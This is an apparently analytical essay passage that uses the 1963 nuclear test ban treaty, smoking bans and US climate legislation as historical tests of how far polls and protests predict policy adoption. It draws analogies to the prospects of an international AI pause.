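In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis opened a policy window for a proposal that already existed. Two months earlier, American negotiators had presented a draft treaty banning all but underground tests. The Soviets had rejected it, but it was close to the final treaty.

Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first tried to agree on a complete ban. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, carried messages between them, according to Wittner's *Looking Back*. In December 1962 Khrushchev told Cousins that he wanted a treaty "right away". Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept two to four inspections a year on Soviet soil, and persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. When Kennedy then asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. In April 1963 Cousins spent six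 hours persuading Khrushchev that the dispute came from an honest misunderstanding.

Measures of public support were mixed. In March 72% of Americans had heard of the test-ban discussions, but most doubted that Russia would keep an agreement. No recent protest had matched the claimed size of the 1961 strike. Senator Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, told students that the Senate would probably not approve a test ban that year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*. In May a private count showed a complete ban ten votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

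A limited ban had better prospects. On 27 May Senators Thomas Dodd and Hubert Humphrey, with 32 colleagues, introduced a resolution supporting one. Dodd's support mattered more than most because he had been a prominent critic of a complete ban. With the president in favour and 34 senators on record, a careful observer could have given a limited ban good odds in the Senate if Khrushchev agreed to it. But Khrushchev had refused one before, so a fair estimate of its overall chances would have been about one in four, and a complete ban's chances would have been much lower.

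### From the June speech to the Senate vote

After meeting Khrushchev, Cousins urged Kennedy to offer the Soviet people a new relationship, and drafted material for a speech. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He announced talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly accepted the idea of a limited ban. The talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a treaty ten days later.

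The Senate's vote was easy to forecast by then. On 29 July officials were predicting 80 to 83 votes in favour and about 20 against, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. This makes it harder to accept the account in JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, in which Kennedy spent two months winning over "a fearful public and a divided Senate". But the officials may have been exaggerating their chances, and they made the forecast knowing that a campaign was coming.

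Cousins organised a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to promote the treaty. Kennedy made concessions to the treaty's critics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff obtained promises of more underground testing and of readiness to resume atmospheric tests. On 9 September, as the Senate debate began, Kennedy agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and most Republican senators backed the treaty (Council for a Livable World, *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009)).

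Graham thinks published polls were decisive at this stage because they showed senators who had opposed Kennedy on similar issues that they had nothing to gain from a fight. There were 23 such senators, and with about a dozen more they could have defeated the treaty. The polls probably discouraged some of them, but officials had predicted a comfortable margin before Gallup's August poll.

### Pressure, leaders and detection

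Wittner gives much of the credit for the treaty to the movement against testing, which in his account helped bring about the 1958 moratorium and later supplied the go-between. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling had persuaded the president, rather than the arms controllers inside the government. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers, so he had no obvious reason to credit others instead.

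Graham gives protest less weight. Most Americans favoured a joint ban in 1955, before SANE existed, so the movement did not create that majority. Its main argument, that a ban would reduce fallout, did not persuade many people either. In the July 1963 Harris poll, only 10% of the public backed a ban mainly for that reason. Graham also blames campaigners for the treaty's limits. In his view, they spent years promoting a moratorium when they could have mobilised the majority for a joint ban, and Kennedy settled for a limited treaty without knowing how popular a verified joint ban would be.

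Part of this argument supports Wittner. Graham reports that neither Kennedy's staff nor his pollster understood the polls, and that Kennedy learned of the support for a treaty from how crowds responded to his speeches. If so, the silent majority can't have had much influence on his decision to negotiate, whereas organised campaigners had direct access to him. Better polling would not have secured a complete ban, because the Soviets still refused the inspections that the Senate wanted.

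Other historians explain the treaty by the leaders' strategic aims. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats it as part of a wider settlement in Europe, which included keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. This approach explains the timing better than protest does. Washington had offered a limited ban several times since 1959, but Moscow didn't accept one until 1963. American marches can hardly account for Moscow's change of position, but the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China might.

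The treaty's form reflects which tests countries could detect. They could already detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the tester's borders, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1958 scientists told Eisenhower that instruments could distinguish them, but later analysis found this much more difficult, and the argument over inspections followed. A limited ban avoided that argument by leaving out underground tests. Such a ban could have avoided it in 1959 too, so better detection doesn't explain the treaty's timing.

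Protest probably helped force presidents to deal with nuclear testing, and fallout made a ban on atmospheric tests the obvious first step. But there could be no treaty until Khrushchev agreed, and American polls and protests couldn't show whether he would. Public support in one country for an international AI pause likewise doesn't show whether other governments would agree to it.

### What the treaty left legal

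The treaty was viable as a limited ban. It is still in force, and none of the three original signatories has tested in the atmosphere since. But SANE's first advertisement had called for all countries to suspend all testing. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the tester's borders, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

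The partial victory also weakened the movement. Boyer reports that the share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Opposition to nuclear weapons did not become a mass movement in America again until the freeze campaign of the 1980s.

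In 1994, 80% of Americans polled said the president should push for a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States signed a treaty banning them in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against.

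## Testing the method on smoking restrictions

When the US Surgeon General reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, Americans could smoke almost anywhere, including in offices, aeroplanes and hospital waiting rooms. By 2007 California, New York City, Ireland and England had banned smoking in bars. Unlike the nuclear test ban, this case tests the method on a policy opposed by a rich domestic industry, as many AI rules would be. But like the test ban, it is a famous success, so it can't supply a base rate.

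The claim to test for observers in 1964 and 1980 is that California would ban smoking in its restaurants and bars by the end of 1998. California had done so by 2003, so the claim for an observer that year is that New York City, Ireland and England would follow by the end of 2007.

### After the Surgeon General's report

An observer in 1964 could have learned little from polls about the prospects for smoking restrictions. In a government survey that year, 52% of adults wanted smoking allowed in fewer places and about 30% supported ending the sale of cigarettes, but nobody seems to have asked about a ban in restaurants. The Surgeon General's report greatly changed what Americans believed about the dangers of smoking, but its first effect on support for regulation was brief. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* (Marshall, 2014) cites polling in which support for a warning on cigarette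 packets was 65% the day before the report came out, 72% a few days later and 64% after six weeks. Congress made the warning compulsory from 1966.

Nobody was campaigning for smoke-free restaurants. The Surgeon General had written about harm to smokers, and roughly four in ten adults smoked. *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000) reports that the American Heart Association was still handing out cigarettes at its board meetings in the early 1970s. Earlier bans were also a discouraging precedent. *Policies Restricting Smoking in Public Places and the Workplace* (1986), a chapter of a later Surgeon General's report, notes that a dozen states had banned cigarettes outright around the turn of the century and that all of them had dropped their bans by 1927.

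A careful observer would have put the chance of a California ban well below 5%. That estimate would have been sensible mainly because no bill, sponsor or campaign existed, and only slightly because of the polls.

### Minnesota's separate sections

The campaign for non-smokers began small. Edward Brandt, a former member of the Minnesota House who was sick of making deals in smoke-filled rooms, worked to set up an Association for Non-Smokers Rights in 1973, according to KAXE (2025). Two years later the legislature passed Representative Phyllis Kahn's bill banning smoking in public places and workplaces except in designated areas.

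Minnesota's law became the model for other states. They passed 29 smoking laws between 1975 and 1979, compared with nine in the previous five years. Glantz and Balbach call Minnesota's law the last clean-air law to pass without vigorous opposition from the tobacco industry. When Californian campaigners tried to copy it, the industry kept their bill from leaving committee.

### Around 1980

By 1980 pollsters were asking about bans directly, but their results depended on whether they offered a compromise.

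| Question | Pollster and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban smoking in public places? | Roper, 1976 | 51% yes, 44% no |
| Public places: ban, separate sections or no restrictions? | Gallup, 1978 | 16% ban, 68% sections |
| Smoking in restaurants | Roper, 1978 | 23% ban, 73% sections |
| Ban the sale of cigarettes? | Gallup, 1978 | 19% yes |
| Ban smoking in public places? | Roper, 1982 | 41% yes, 54% no |

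The two Roper results on public places, which Marist Poll reports, suggest that support for a full ban was falling. Separate smoking sections were popular, but California's voters had just rejected them twice, in 1978 and 1980. A loose network of campaigners called Group Against Smoking Pollution had collected enough signatures to put the question on the ballot both times.

| Ballot measure | Early support | Spending for | Spending against | Result |
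|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 5, California, 1978 | 68% | $633,000 | $6.4 million | Lost, with 45.6% |
| Proposition 10, California, 1980 | 72% | $708,000 | $2.7 million | Lost, with 46.6% |
| Proposition P, San Francisco, 1983 | About 2 to 1 | About $125,000 | Over $1 million | Won by 1,259 votes |

The industry's polling shows how Proposition 5 lost a lead of that size. Its pollster found that 71% would vote yes if the measure cost taxpayers $500,000, but only 41% if it cost $20 million. Consultants then produced an estimate of $43 million, nearly half of it for no-smoking signs in state buildings. They had miscalculated a square root by a factor of 1,000, and the correct estimate for the signs was $19,700. Stanton Glantz, the campaign's scientific adviser and later its historian, explained the mistake at press conferences, but few of the reporters knew what a square root was, and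 the advertisements continued.

Glantz is hardly a neutral source, but he and Balbach quote the companies' internal documents at length. One of these, *Campaign Report-Proposition 5* (Pepples, 1978), warned that the fight in California was not over. The warning was well founded, since 71% of voters still said after the election that they would support some regulation of smoking in public.

In December 1980 a careful observer would have seen two defeats, a hostile legislature and at most a quarter of the public preferring a full ban in restaurants. A 5% chance of a ban in restaurants and bars by 1998 would have seemed generous. That estimate turned out to be the worst of the three, as the one made at the 1956 election was for the test ban. However, the observer would have been right about the next few years, including that the voters who rejected Proposition 10 would not soon accept something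 stricter.

### From city councils to California's bars

After the second defeat, the campaigners turned to city councils, where members listened to their neighbours and the industry's lobbyists had less influence. Ukiah, a small town north of San Francisco, passed the first new ordinance in July 1981, and 21 cities and counties had passed one by May 1983. San Francisco's supervisors then voted 10 to 1 to require employers to accommodate non-smokers, and to provide a smoke-free work area if the two sides couldn't agree. The industry paid for a petition to force a referendum, which became Proposition P.

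Glantz had told supporters that the campaign would win if it raised $150,000 and lose if it raised $100,000. It raised about $125,000 and narrowly won. By October 1988, 158 California cities and counties had workplace smoking ordinances. The chairman of the tobacco company Brown and Williamson had warned in 1986 that the industry could lose "as decisively in bits and pieces" as it could to a state or federal law.

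Congress passed no general law, but it did restrict smoking on aeroplanes. In 1987 the House voted 198 to 193 to ban smoking on short flights, as an amendment to a transport spending bill. According to CDC, the federal public health agency, the ban began on 23 April 1988 and covered domestic flights of up to two hours. Congress later extended it to nearly all domestic flights, and the extension took effect in February 1990. Support for a ban on flights was 43% in a 1978 poll and 67% in a differently worded 1987 poll.

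In 1994 California's legislature banned smoking in most indoor workplaces, though it had earlier refused even to require separate smoking sections. The ban covered restaurants from 1995 and bars from 1998. Because of the local laws, the campaigners had gained a business ally in the state restaurant association, which preferred one statewide rule to a different rule in every town. Glantz himself opposed the bill because he doubted that the legislature would pass a strong one. That November Philip Morris asked voters to replace the law with a weaker one, and they rejected the proposal by 71% to 29%.

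| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota requires separate areas | 1975 | 11 (from the Surgeon General's report) |
| San Francisco protects non-smokers at work | 1983 | 8 |
| Ban covers nearly all US domestic flights | 1990 | 7 |
| California's bars | 1998 | 8 |
| New York City's restaurants and bars | 2003 | 5 |
| Ireland's workplaces, including pubs | 2004 | 1 |
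| England's workplaces, including pubs | 2007 | 3 |

None of these steps followed a mass march. The Californians printed leaflets, lobbied councillors and collected signatures from people queuing to see *The Empire Strikes Back*. Someone who measured support by turnout at marches would have found almost none in either 1978, when the campaigners lost, or 1994, when they won.

### The early 2000s

Gallup had by then been asking the same question for years, offering three answers: a total ban, separate smoking areas or no restrictions. Moore's *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places* gives the share who chose a total ban.

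| Place | 1987 | 1994 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 17% | 38% | 45% | 54% |
| Workplaces | 17% | 32% | 36% | 41% |
| Bars | Not asked | Not asked | 23% | 29% |

When New York City's ban began in March 2003, a full ban in bars was therefore the first choice of less than a quarter of Americans. Riffkin's *Americans Favor Ban on Smoking in Public, but Not Total Ban* puts support for making smoking in all public places "totally illegal" at 31% in 2003. But in 2004, 58% told Gallup they favoured a law in their state against smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars. Both were yes-or-no questions about much the same policy, yet the results differed by 27 points.

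An AI pause likewise gets much more support on a yes-or-no question than when people can choose slower development instead. The smoking polls show that a policy can pass even when most people would prefer something milder. New Yorkers may have favored a bar ban more than other Americans did, but probably not by enough to make it most people's first choice there.

In 2003, a smoking ban's sponsors were a better guide to its prospects than the polls. New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, had proposed the city's ban himself, and Ireland's health minister had announced one that January, so an observer could have given both bans good odds. England's outcome was harder to predict. Its government planned to exempt pubs that served no food, until MPs voted by 384 to 184 in February 2006 to include all pubs in the ban. Party leaders had let MPs vote as they liked, so counting supporters of the government's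 bill would have missed the majority for a stricter one.

### Congress and the 59 federal proposals

The United States still has no general federal ban on smoking in restaurants or bars, so someone who predicted in 1980 that Congress would never pass one has been right for 46 years. By July 2015, according to Gallup, 24 states and the District of Columbia had smoking laws covering workplaces, restaurants and bars. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (2026), the organisation that grew out of the California campaign, is still trying to end smoking in casinos.

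Marshall matched 59 federal tobacco proposals since the 1960s with national polls. The government adopted 56% of those that had majority support and 19% of those that lacked it. Two proposals had unclear polls. For the other 57, those shares imply 23 adoptions out of 41 with majority support and 3 out of 16 without it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 for having a majority and 0.28 for lacking one, compared with 1.28 and 0.67 in Monroe's figures for all issues. Lacking a majority would cut a tobacco proposal's chance of adoption from a 5% base rate to about 1.4%.

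This is the strongest evidence so far that a low poll result should count against a proposal, but it rests on three cases. If three more of the unpopular proposals had passed, the ratio would have been 0.58. The result also depends on which poll the researcher picks. For example, a ban on smoking in bars in 2004 could have been counted as either popular or unpopular. The institution mattered too, with federal agencies backing 86% of the proposals they dealt with and Congress backing half.

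### Why opinion moved

The Surgeon General's 2006 report, *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke*, attributes the growing momentum for smoke-free places to scientific evidence that smoke harms bystanders. The timing only partly fits, because the first large studies linking lung cancer in non-smokers to a spouse's smoking appeared in 1981, six years after Minnesota's law. Annoyance and suspicion had been enough to win separate sections. By 1978, nearly six in ten Americans already believed that smoking endangered non-smokers, and the pollsters at Roper told the tobacco industry that this was "the most dangerous development" it had yet faced.

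Evidence mattered more in the move from smoking sections to bans. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and that separating smokers within the same air space does not eliminate exposure. Anyone who accepted both conclusions had reason to think smoking sections were inadequate. For AI, the equivalent would be evidence that mandatory safety standards had failed to contain a danger people already believed in.

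The share of adults who smoked also fell, from about 40% in the 1970s to about 20%, but this explains only a small part of the rise in support for bans. In Gallup's 2005 survey, 31% of smokers and about 60% of non-smokers wanted a full smoking ban in restaurants. If 40% of adults had still smoked and each group had held the same views, total support would have been about 49% instead of 54%. The decline in smoking therefore accounts for about five points of the 37-point rise since 1987, and most of the rest came from people changing their minds. The decline probably mattered more to politicians and restaurant owners, who had less reason to fear a backlash from smokers.

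Disclosures about the tobacco companies sometimes helped. In 1983 a San Francisco television station made the campaign against Proposition P disclose in its advertisements that tobacco companies were paying for them, and the industry's consultants blamed this for making money an issue in the last days of the campaign. Millions of pages of internal documents later showed that the companies had known for decades that nicotine was addictive. Most of these documents became public after California passed its 1994 law, so they may have helped the bans in New York and England but can't explain how the bans began.

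Bans also spread because people could see them working nearby. Julianna Pacheco found that people living closer to a state with a ban were more likely to support one, and that their own politicians eventually responded (University of Michigan, *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans*).

### Support once a ban is in force

The clearest evidence that a ban can increase support for itself comes from Ireland. Fong, Hyland and colleagues telephoned 769 Irish smokers shortly before the 2004 law and surveyed them again eight or nine months after it. Support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and in restaurants from 45% to 77%. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* report similar changes.

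| Country and group | Support for smoke-free bars before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, smokers | 13% | 46% | No figure |
| New Zealand, all adults | 56% | 69% | No figure |
| New Zealand, smokers | 22% | 42% | No figure |
| France, smokers | 29% | 61% | 77% |
| France, non-smokers | 62% | 82% | 88% |

Support was already growing in New Zealand before the law, so part of the rise there would have happened anyway. This is less of a concern for the Irish study, because the researchers also followed 416 smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law at the time. A rise of 33 points in under a year is also far more than opinion usually changes in that time, and in France support kept rising for years.

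Newer bans, such as those in parks and on campuses, show a similar tendency. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* (Boderie, Sheikh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 107 reports on them and found that support generally rose after a ban took effect, though 67 of the reports asked only about hypothetical bans. Not every ban wins smokers over. *Public responses to a comprehensive smoking ban* found that strong majorities of smokers opposed the ban, and that the heaviest users of bars and clubs were the most hostile. Marshall found that opinion on federal tobacco measures moved towards the outcome by less than one point a year on average.

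Researchers can only survey people about bans that governments adopted, and governments tend to adopt bans where they expect people to accept them. Countries where pub-goers would have strongly resisted a ban probably never tried one. Restrictions can also lose support, as cigarette bans did in the American states that adopted them around 1900.

Even with those limits, a poll taken before a law is adopted may seriously understate support afterwards, particularly among the people the law restricts. Any later rise in support matters for whether a policy would last, but it helps much less with getting the policy passed, because legislators have to vote when they have only the lower figure. They can, however, look at places that acted earlier, so Ireland's result was more useful to England than to Ireland.

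An AI pause might not gain support in the same way. Irish smokers could see within weeks that the pubs were still open and the air was cleaner. The main benefit of a pause would be a disaster that didn't happen, which would be harder to see than harms such as delayed medicines. Research on government spending also suggests that people want less additional spending once spending has risen. But *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion* (Pacheco, 2013) found that Americans who had lived with restaurant smoking bans for longer were more supportive of further smoking restrictions.

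Growing support for limits on where people smoke did not turn into support for outlawing smoking. In Gallup's surveys, 14% wanted smoking made illegal in 1990 and 16% in 2005. Route Fifty's *Poll Finds One-Quarter of Americans Believe Smoking Should be Banned* (2018) reports a record 25%. Campaigners who hope that mild AI rules will gradually make people want a pause may find that the public accepts each rule but still doesn't want a pause.

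### Forty years against four

California banned smoking in bars 34 years after the Surgeon General's report, and England did so 43 years after it. Many AI forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years, so AI policy can't follow the same gradual path, because a pause that took as long would come much too late. Local restrictions would also work less well for AI. A town that bans smoking in its restaurants protects the people eating there whatever the next town does, but a town that stops an AI company from training models may only move the work elsewhere.

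The comparison is still useful if each observer looks only four years ahead, roughly the time today's observers have between December 2026 and the end of 2030. In 1964 and 1980 the pessimist would have been right, since California had no bar ban by 1968 or 1984. In 2003 the pessimist would have been wrong about New York, Ireland and England. Low support for a full ban was misleading over 18 years, but it was a good guide over four years except where a strong sponsor had already taken up a policy that was working somewhere else.

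The later bans were quick because California had shown that bars could survive one. No country has yet paused advanced AI, so a government considering a pause has no such example to copy. In that respect, its position is closer to Minnesota's in 1975 than to Ireland's in 2004.

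## Testing the method on United States climate law

The Senate warned against the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997, and Congress did not pass a large climate law until August 2022. Less than three years later, it repealed many of that law's tax credits. This record includes several defeats and a partial reversal, which the test ban and smoking cases mostly lack.

The forecast to test is that Congress would pass a major law to cut US greenhouse gas emissions within four years, the same period used for smoking. Observers could have made this forecast in 1997, 2009, 2019 and 2021.

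### 1997: a unanimous Senate and a willing public

On 25 July 1997 the US Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). Governments were then negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. The resolution said the United States should not sign such a treaty unless developing countries also accepted commitments and the treaty would not seriously harm the American economy (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Senate Report 105-54*, 1997). It had 64 cosponsors from both parties (ProPublica, *S.RES.98*).

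The 95–0 vote was good evidence of opposition only to a treaty that exempted countries such as China and India, not to climate policy in general, because many senators who wanted to cut emissions accepted both conditions. Kyoto did exempt those countries, and the Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *The New Byrd-Hagel* (2009).

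The public seemed willing to act. Pew Research Center's *Americans Support Action on Global Warming*, a survey from November 1997, found that 73% would pay five cents more for a gallon of petrol to reduce warming. In a separate half of the sample, 60% would pay 25 cents more. But 70% thought rich and poor countries should share the effort equally, a view close to the Senate's. India Environment Portal's *The runaway verdict* (1997) reports a New York Times poll in which 65% wanted the United States to cut its emissions "regardless of what other countries do". Someone could hold both views without contradiction if they wanted the United States to start but still expected other countries to do their share.

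Only 1% of respondents in the Pew survey named the environment as the country's most important problem, and there had been no large American march about climate. The Senate vote and the low priority the public gave the issue correctly suggested that no law would pass by the end of 2001, while the answers to the questions about petrol prices suggested that one would.

Opinion was also becoming more partisan, which the national totals did not show. Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook surveyed Americans before and after that autumn's heavy news coverage and reported the results in Resources for the Future's *American Opinion on Global Warming*. The share who thought the world was warming rose only from 77% to 79%. But the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew from 4 points to 17, and among people who said they knew little about the subject it grew from 1 point to 20. This second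 group had apparently followed party leaders. The party gap on AI is modest now but could widen just as fast.

### From 43 senators to a House majority

In October 2003 the Senate voted on a bill from the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman. It would have returned emissions to their 2000 level by 2010, and its sponsors had said they would count more than 40 votes as a success (American Institute of Physics' *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003)). The bill failed 43 to 55. "We've lost a big battle today, but we'll win over time," McCain said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003). A revised version got only 38 votes in 2005.

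Polls in those years found that people supported the goal of cutting emissions much more than the likely ways of reaching it. In *Americans on Climate Change* (2005), eight in ten supported the targets of a draft McCain–Lieberman bill, but only a third would take steps with significant costs. *Americans consider global warming an urgent threat, according to poll* (2007) reports that 67% opposed a carbon tax on petrol and 71% opposed one on electricity.

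Prospects looked much better in 2009. Both presidential candidates had supported cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Democrats had large majorities in both chambers, with 58 senators in January and 60 for part of the year. In June the House passed the Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill 219 to 212. Historically, about half of the bills that passed the House had become law.

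Polls in 2009 contained warning signs. In January, global warming ranked last of 20 issues in Pew Research Center (2009), with 30% calling it a top priority. The recession had pushed other concerns down too. Pew Research Center's *Economy, Jobs Trump All Other Policy Priorities In 2009* (2009) shows that the share calling the environment a top priority fell from 56% to 41% in a year. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) found that in October half of Americans favoured limits on companies' carbon emissions even if energy prices rose, while 39% opposed them. But 55% had heard nothing about cap and trade, and the 14% who had heard a lot opposed emissions limits by two to one. That group included more Republicans than Democrats, so this doesn't prove that learning about the policy turned people against it.

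Advocates could get more favourable poll results by describing the bill differently. Levi's *Facing Reality on Climate Politics* criticises a poll that an environmental group used to argue that the House vote had helped members in close races. The poll question did not mention cap and trade and described a bill that would "create millions of new jobs".

The Senate never voted on Waxman–Markey. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, gave up on passing a climate bill in July 2010, when no version had any prospect of 60 votes. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill that spring was a trigger event, but it hurt the legislation's chances because the Senate's negotiators had been offering more offshore drilling in return for support.

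### The dispute over 2009

The national majority had little influence over the senators whose votes the bill still needed. Democrats from states that mined or burned a lot of coal were always likely to vote no. In the House, 44 Democrats voted no, and the bill passed only because eight Republicans voted for it. The Senate bill also needed Republican votes, and by 2010 no Republican senator would support it.

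In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argues that the climate campaigners chose the wrong strategy. She compares their effort with the campaign for health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Both campaigns faced a recession and a president who left the details to Congress, so she argues that these conditions can't explain why only the climate campaign failed. The climate campaigners relied on the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, in which large companies and environmental groups negotiated a plan that they expected to attract Republicans. Meanwhile, conservative media were telling Republican voters that climate science was a hoax, and Tea Party activists were threatening to unseat moderates in primaries. When those activists shouted down Democrats at town hall meetings in August 2009, health reformers could eventually respond through a national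 network of unions and consumer groups, while the climate campaign had almost nothing comparable.

Joe Romm, who ran a climate blog, replied in Grist that the comparison is less fair than Skocpol suggests because health reform needed only Democratic votes. He puts more of the blame on President Obama, who took up health care first and never gave a major national speech on climate. Romm thinks the biggest mistake was not using reconciliation, the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

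Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that Democrats had rejected that route. On 1 April 2009 the Senate voted 67 to 31 to forbid it for cap and trade (Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00126*), and 26 Democrats voted for the ban (Grist 2009). Negotiators later deleted the ban, though they wrote in their report, in effect, that Congress would not use the procedure anyway (Talking Points Memo's *Climate Change Amendment Stricken From Budget*). Some of the 26 may have objected to the procedure rather than the policy. Still, Romm's plan would have needed about 19 of them to change sides. That same week, senators also voted 89 to 8 against any cap-and-trade system that raised petrol or electricity prices.

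Eric Pooley, a journalist who had joined the Environmental Defense Fund, defended the business coalition in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He thinks the coalition was the main reason the bill passed the House, and that campaigners had no time to build a mass movement while the bill could still pass. He also blames oil companies, which began opposing the bill in earnest that summer. His employer was a leading member of the coalition, but there is some independent evidence that lobbying hurt the bill. Meng and Rode combined share prices with a prediction market on the bill (emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*) and estimated that corporate lobbying cut its chance of passing from 55% to 42% (EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*).

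If that estimate is about right, lobbying significantly lowered the chances of a bill that was never certain to pass. Skocpol's account of the Republican shift explains more of the bill's failure, and Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* accepts that account but adds that few people saw the shift coming. Her claim that a broader movement would have changed the result is harder to believe, because the movement would have had to win over Republicans who feared their own primary voters, or coal-state Democrats whose constituents expected to pay more for electricity.

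An observer in July 2009 could reasonably have given the bill even odds. The April votes were the best available reason to give it lower odds, and they were on the public record before the House voted.

### 2019: no votes in favour

In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution calling for a rapid move to clean energy along with jobs and social programmes. On 26 March the Senate voted on whether to take it up. According to Inside Climate News' *Senate's Green New Deal Vote*, 57 senators voted no, 43 voted "present", and nobody voted yes.

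The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had forced the vote to make Democrats choose between their activists and their moderate voters. The Associated Press's *Senate shuns Green New Deal amid claims of bad faith* (2019) reports that Democrats called it a "sham". The resolution needed 60 votes and was certain to fail, so a yes vote would have achieved nothing and provided material for attack ads. Voting "present" let nearly all Democrats stay together without taking a formal position. The Hill's *Senate blocks Green New Deal* (2019) points out that every Democratic senator then running for president had cosponsored the resolution. Because party leaders on both sides had arranged the vote this way, the zero yes votes don't measure how many senators supported the resolution.

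The polls were little more useful. Climate ranked 17th of 18 priorities in a Pew survey that January. Gustafson and colleagues found that 81% of voters liked a description of the Green New Deal in December 2018, when most had never heard of it. By April support among Republicans had fallen from 64% to 44%. Most forecasters who saw these figures and the Senate vote would have given a major climate law poor odds of passing by early 2023, perhaps one in ten, but one did pass.

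### What the marches contributed

Turnout was the one measure that had risen sharply. Organisers estimated that 400,000 people joined the People's Climate March in New York in September 2014. Six weeks later Republicans won control of the Senate, and no climate law followed for eight years. In September 2019 organisers claimed that 250,000 people joined a climate strike in New York, while the mayor's office estimated 60,000. Congress passed its climate law less than three years later.

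Sisco, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *Global climate marches sharply raise attention to climate change*, found that people in 46 countries searched for climate information much more around big marches. Swim, Geiger and Lengieza (2019) surveyed Americans before and after two marches in 2017 and found that bystanders were somewhat more confident afterwards that people could act together on climate. The best evidence of a political effect comes from Germany, where Fabel and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Youth*, found that the Green Party did better in places where more young people had joined the strikes. Germany has proportional representation and a Green Party that can enter government, so the same strikes would probably lead to fewer seats in the United States.

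No study seems to have isolated the marches' effect on Congress. They most plausibly contributed to the Democratic Party's plans. Activists from the youth-led Sunrise Movement had occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018, and the group's director later sat on the panel that helped write Joe Biden's climate platform. Biden's plan grew to $2 trillion by July 2020. This activism may explain why the party's main bill included climate at all, but it can't explain why the deciding senator voted for it, since he came from a coal state with almost no Green New Deal constituency.

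### 2021 and 2022: fewer senators and a different instrument

When Biden took office in January 2021, 38% of Americans called climate a top priority, ranking it 15th of 19 issues, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by Axios (2021). In Pew's survey, 80% called the economy a top priority and 78% the coronavirus. The pandemic had largely ended mass marches. Democrats had 50 senators, eight fewer than at the start of 2009, and relied on Vice President Kamala Harris to break ties.

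This time Democrats used reconciliation, so they didn't need ten Republican votes, but they did need every Democratic senator. The hardest to persuade was Joe Manchin of West Virginia. While running for the Senate in 2010, he had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a television advertisement. In October 2021 he rejected a programme that would have paid utilities to add clean power and charged those that added too little. The House passed a large package the next month by 220 votes to 213, and in December Manchin said he could not vote for it. In mid-July 2022 he again ruled out climate spending, but on 27 July he and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced an agreement.

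The Inflation Reduction Act passed the Senate on 7 August by 51 votes to 50, with no Republican votes in favour. It offered about $370 billion over ten years, mostly as tax credits for wind, solar and nuclear power, batteries, electric cars and carbon capture. Manchin had also secured continued leasing of federal land and waters for oil and gas. The law's only direct price on greenhouse gases was a charge on some methane emissions.

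Under reconciliation, a provision must affect federal spending or revenue in more than an incidental way, and a carbon tax would have met that test as easily as a tax credit. But the two are nearly opposites politically. A carbon tax raises prices that every household notices and spreads its benefits around the world. Tax credits give money to companies and buyers who know they are getting it, and few taxpayers notice the cost.

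| Forecast made in | Priority ranking | Turnout | Position in Congress | Major law within four years? | Carbon price within four years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1% named the environment as top problem | No large climate march | 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto | No | No |
| 2009 | 20th of 20 | Opponents more visible | House 219–212 in favour | No | No |
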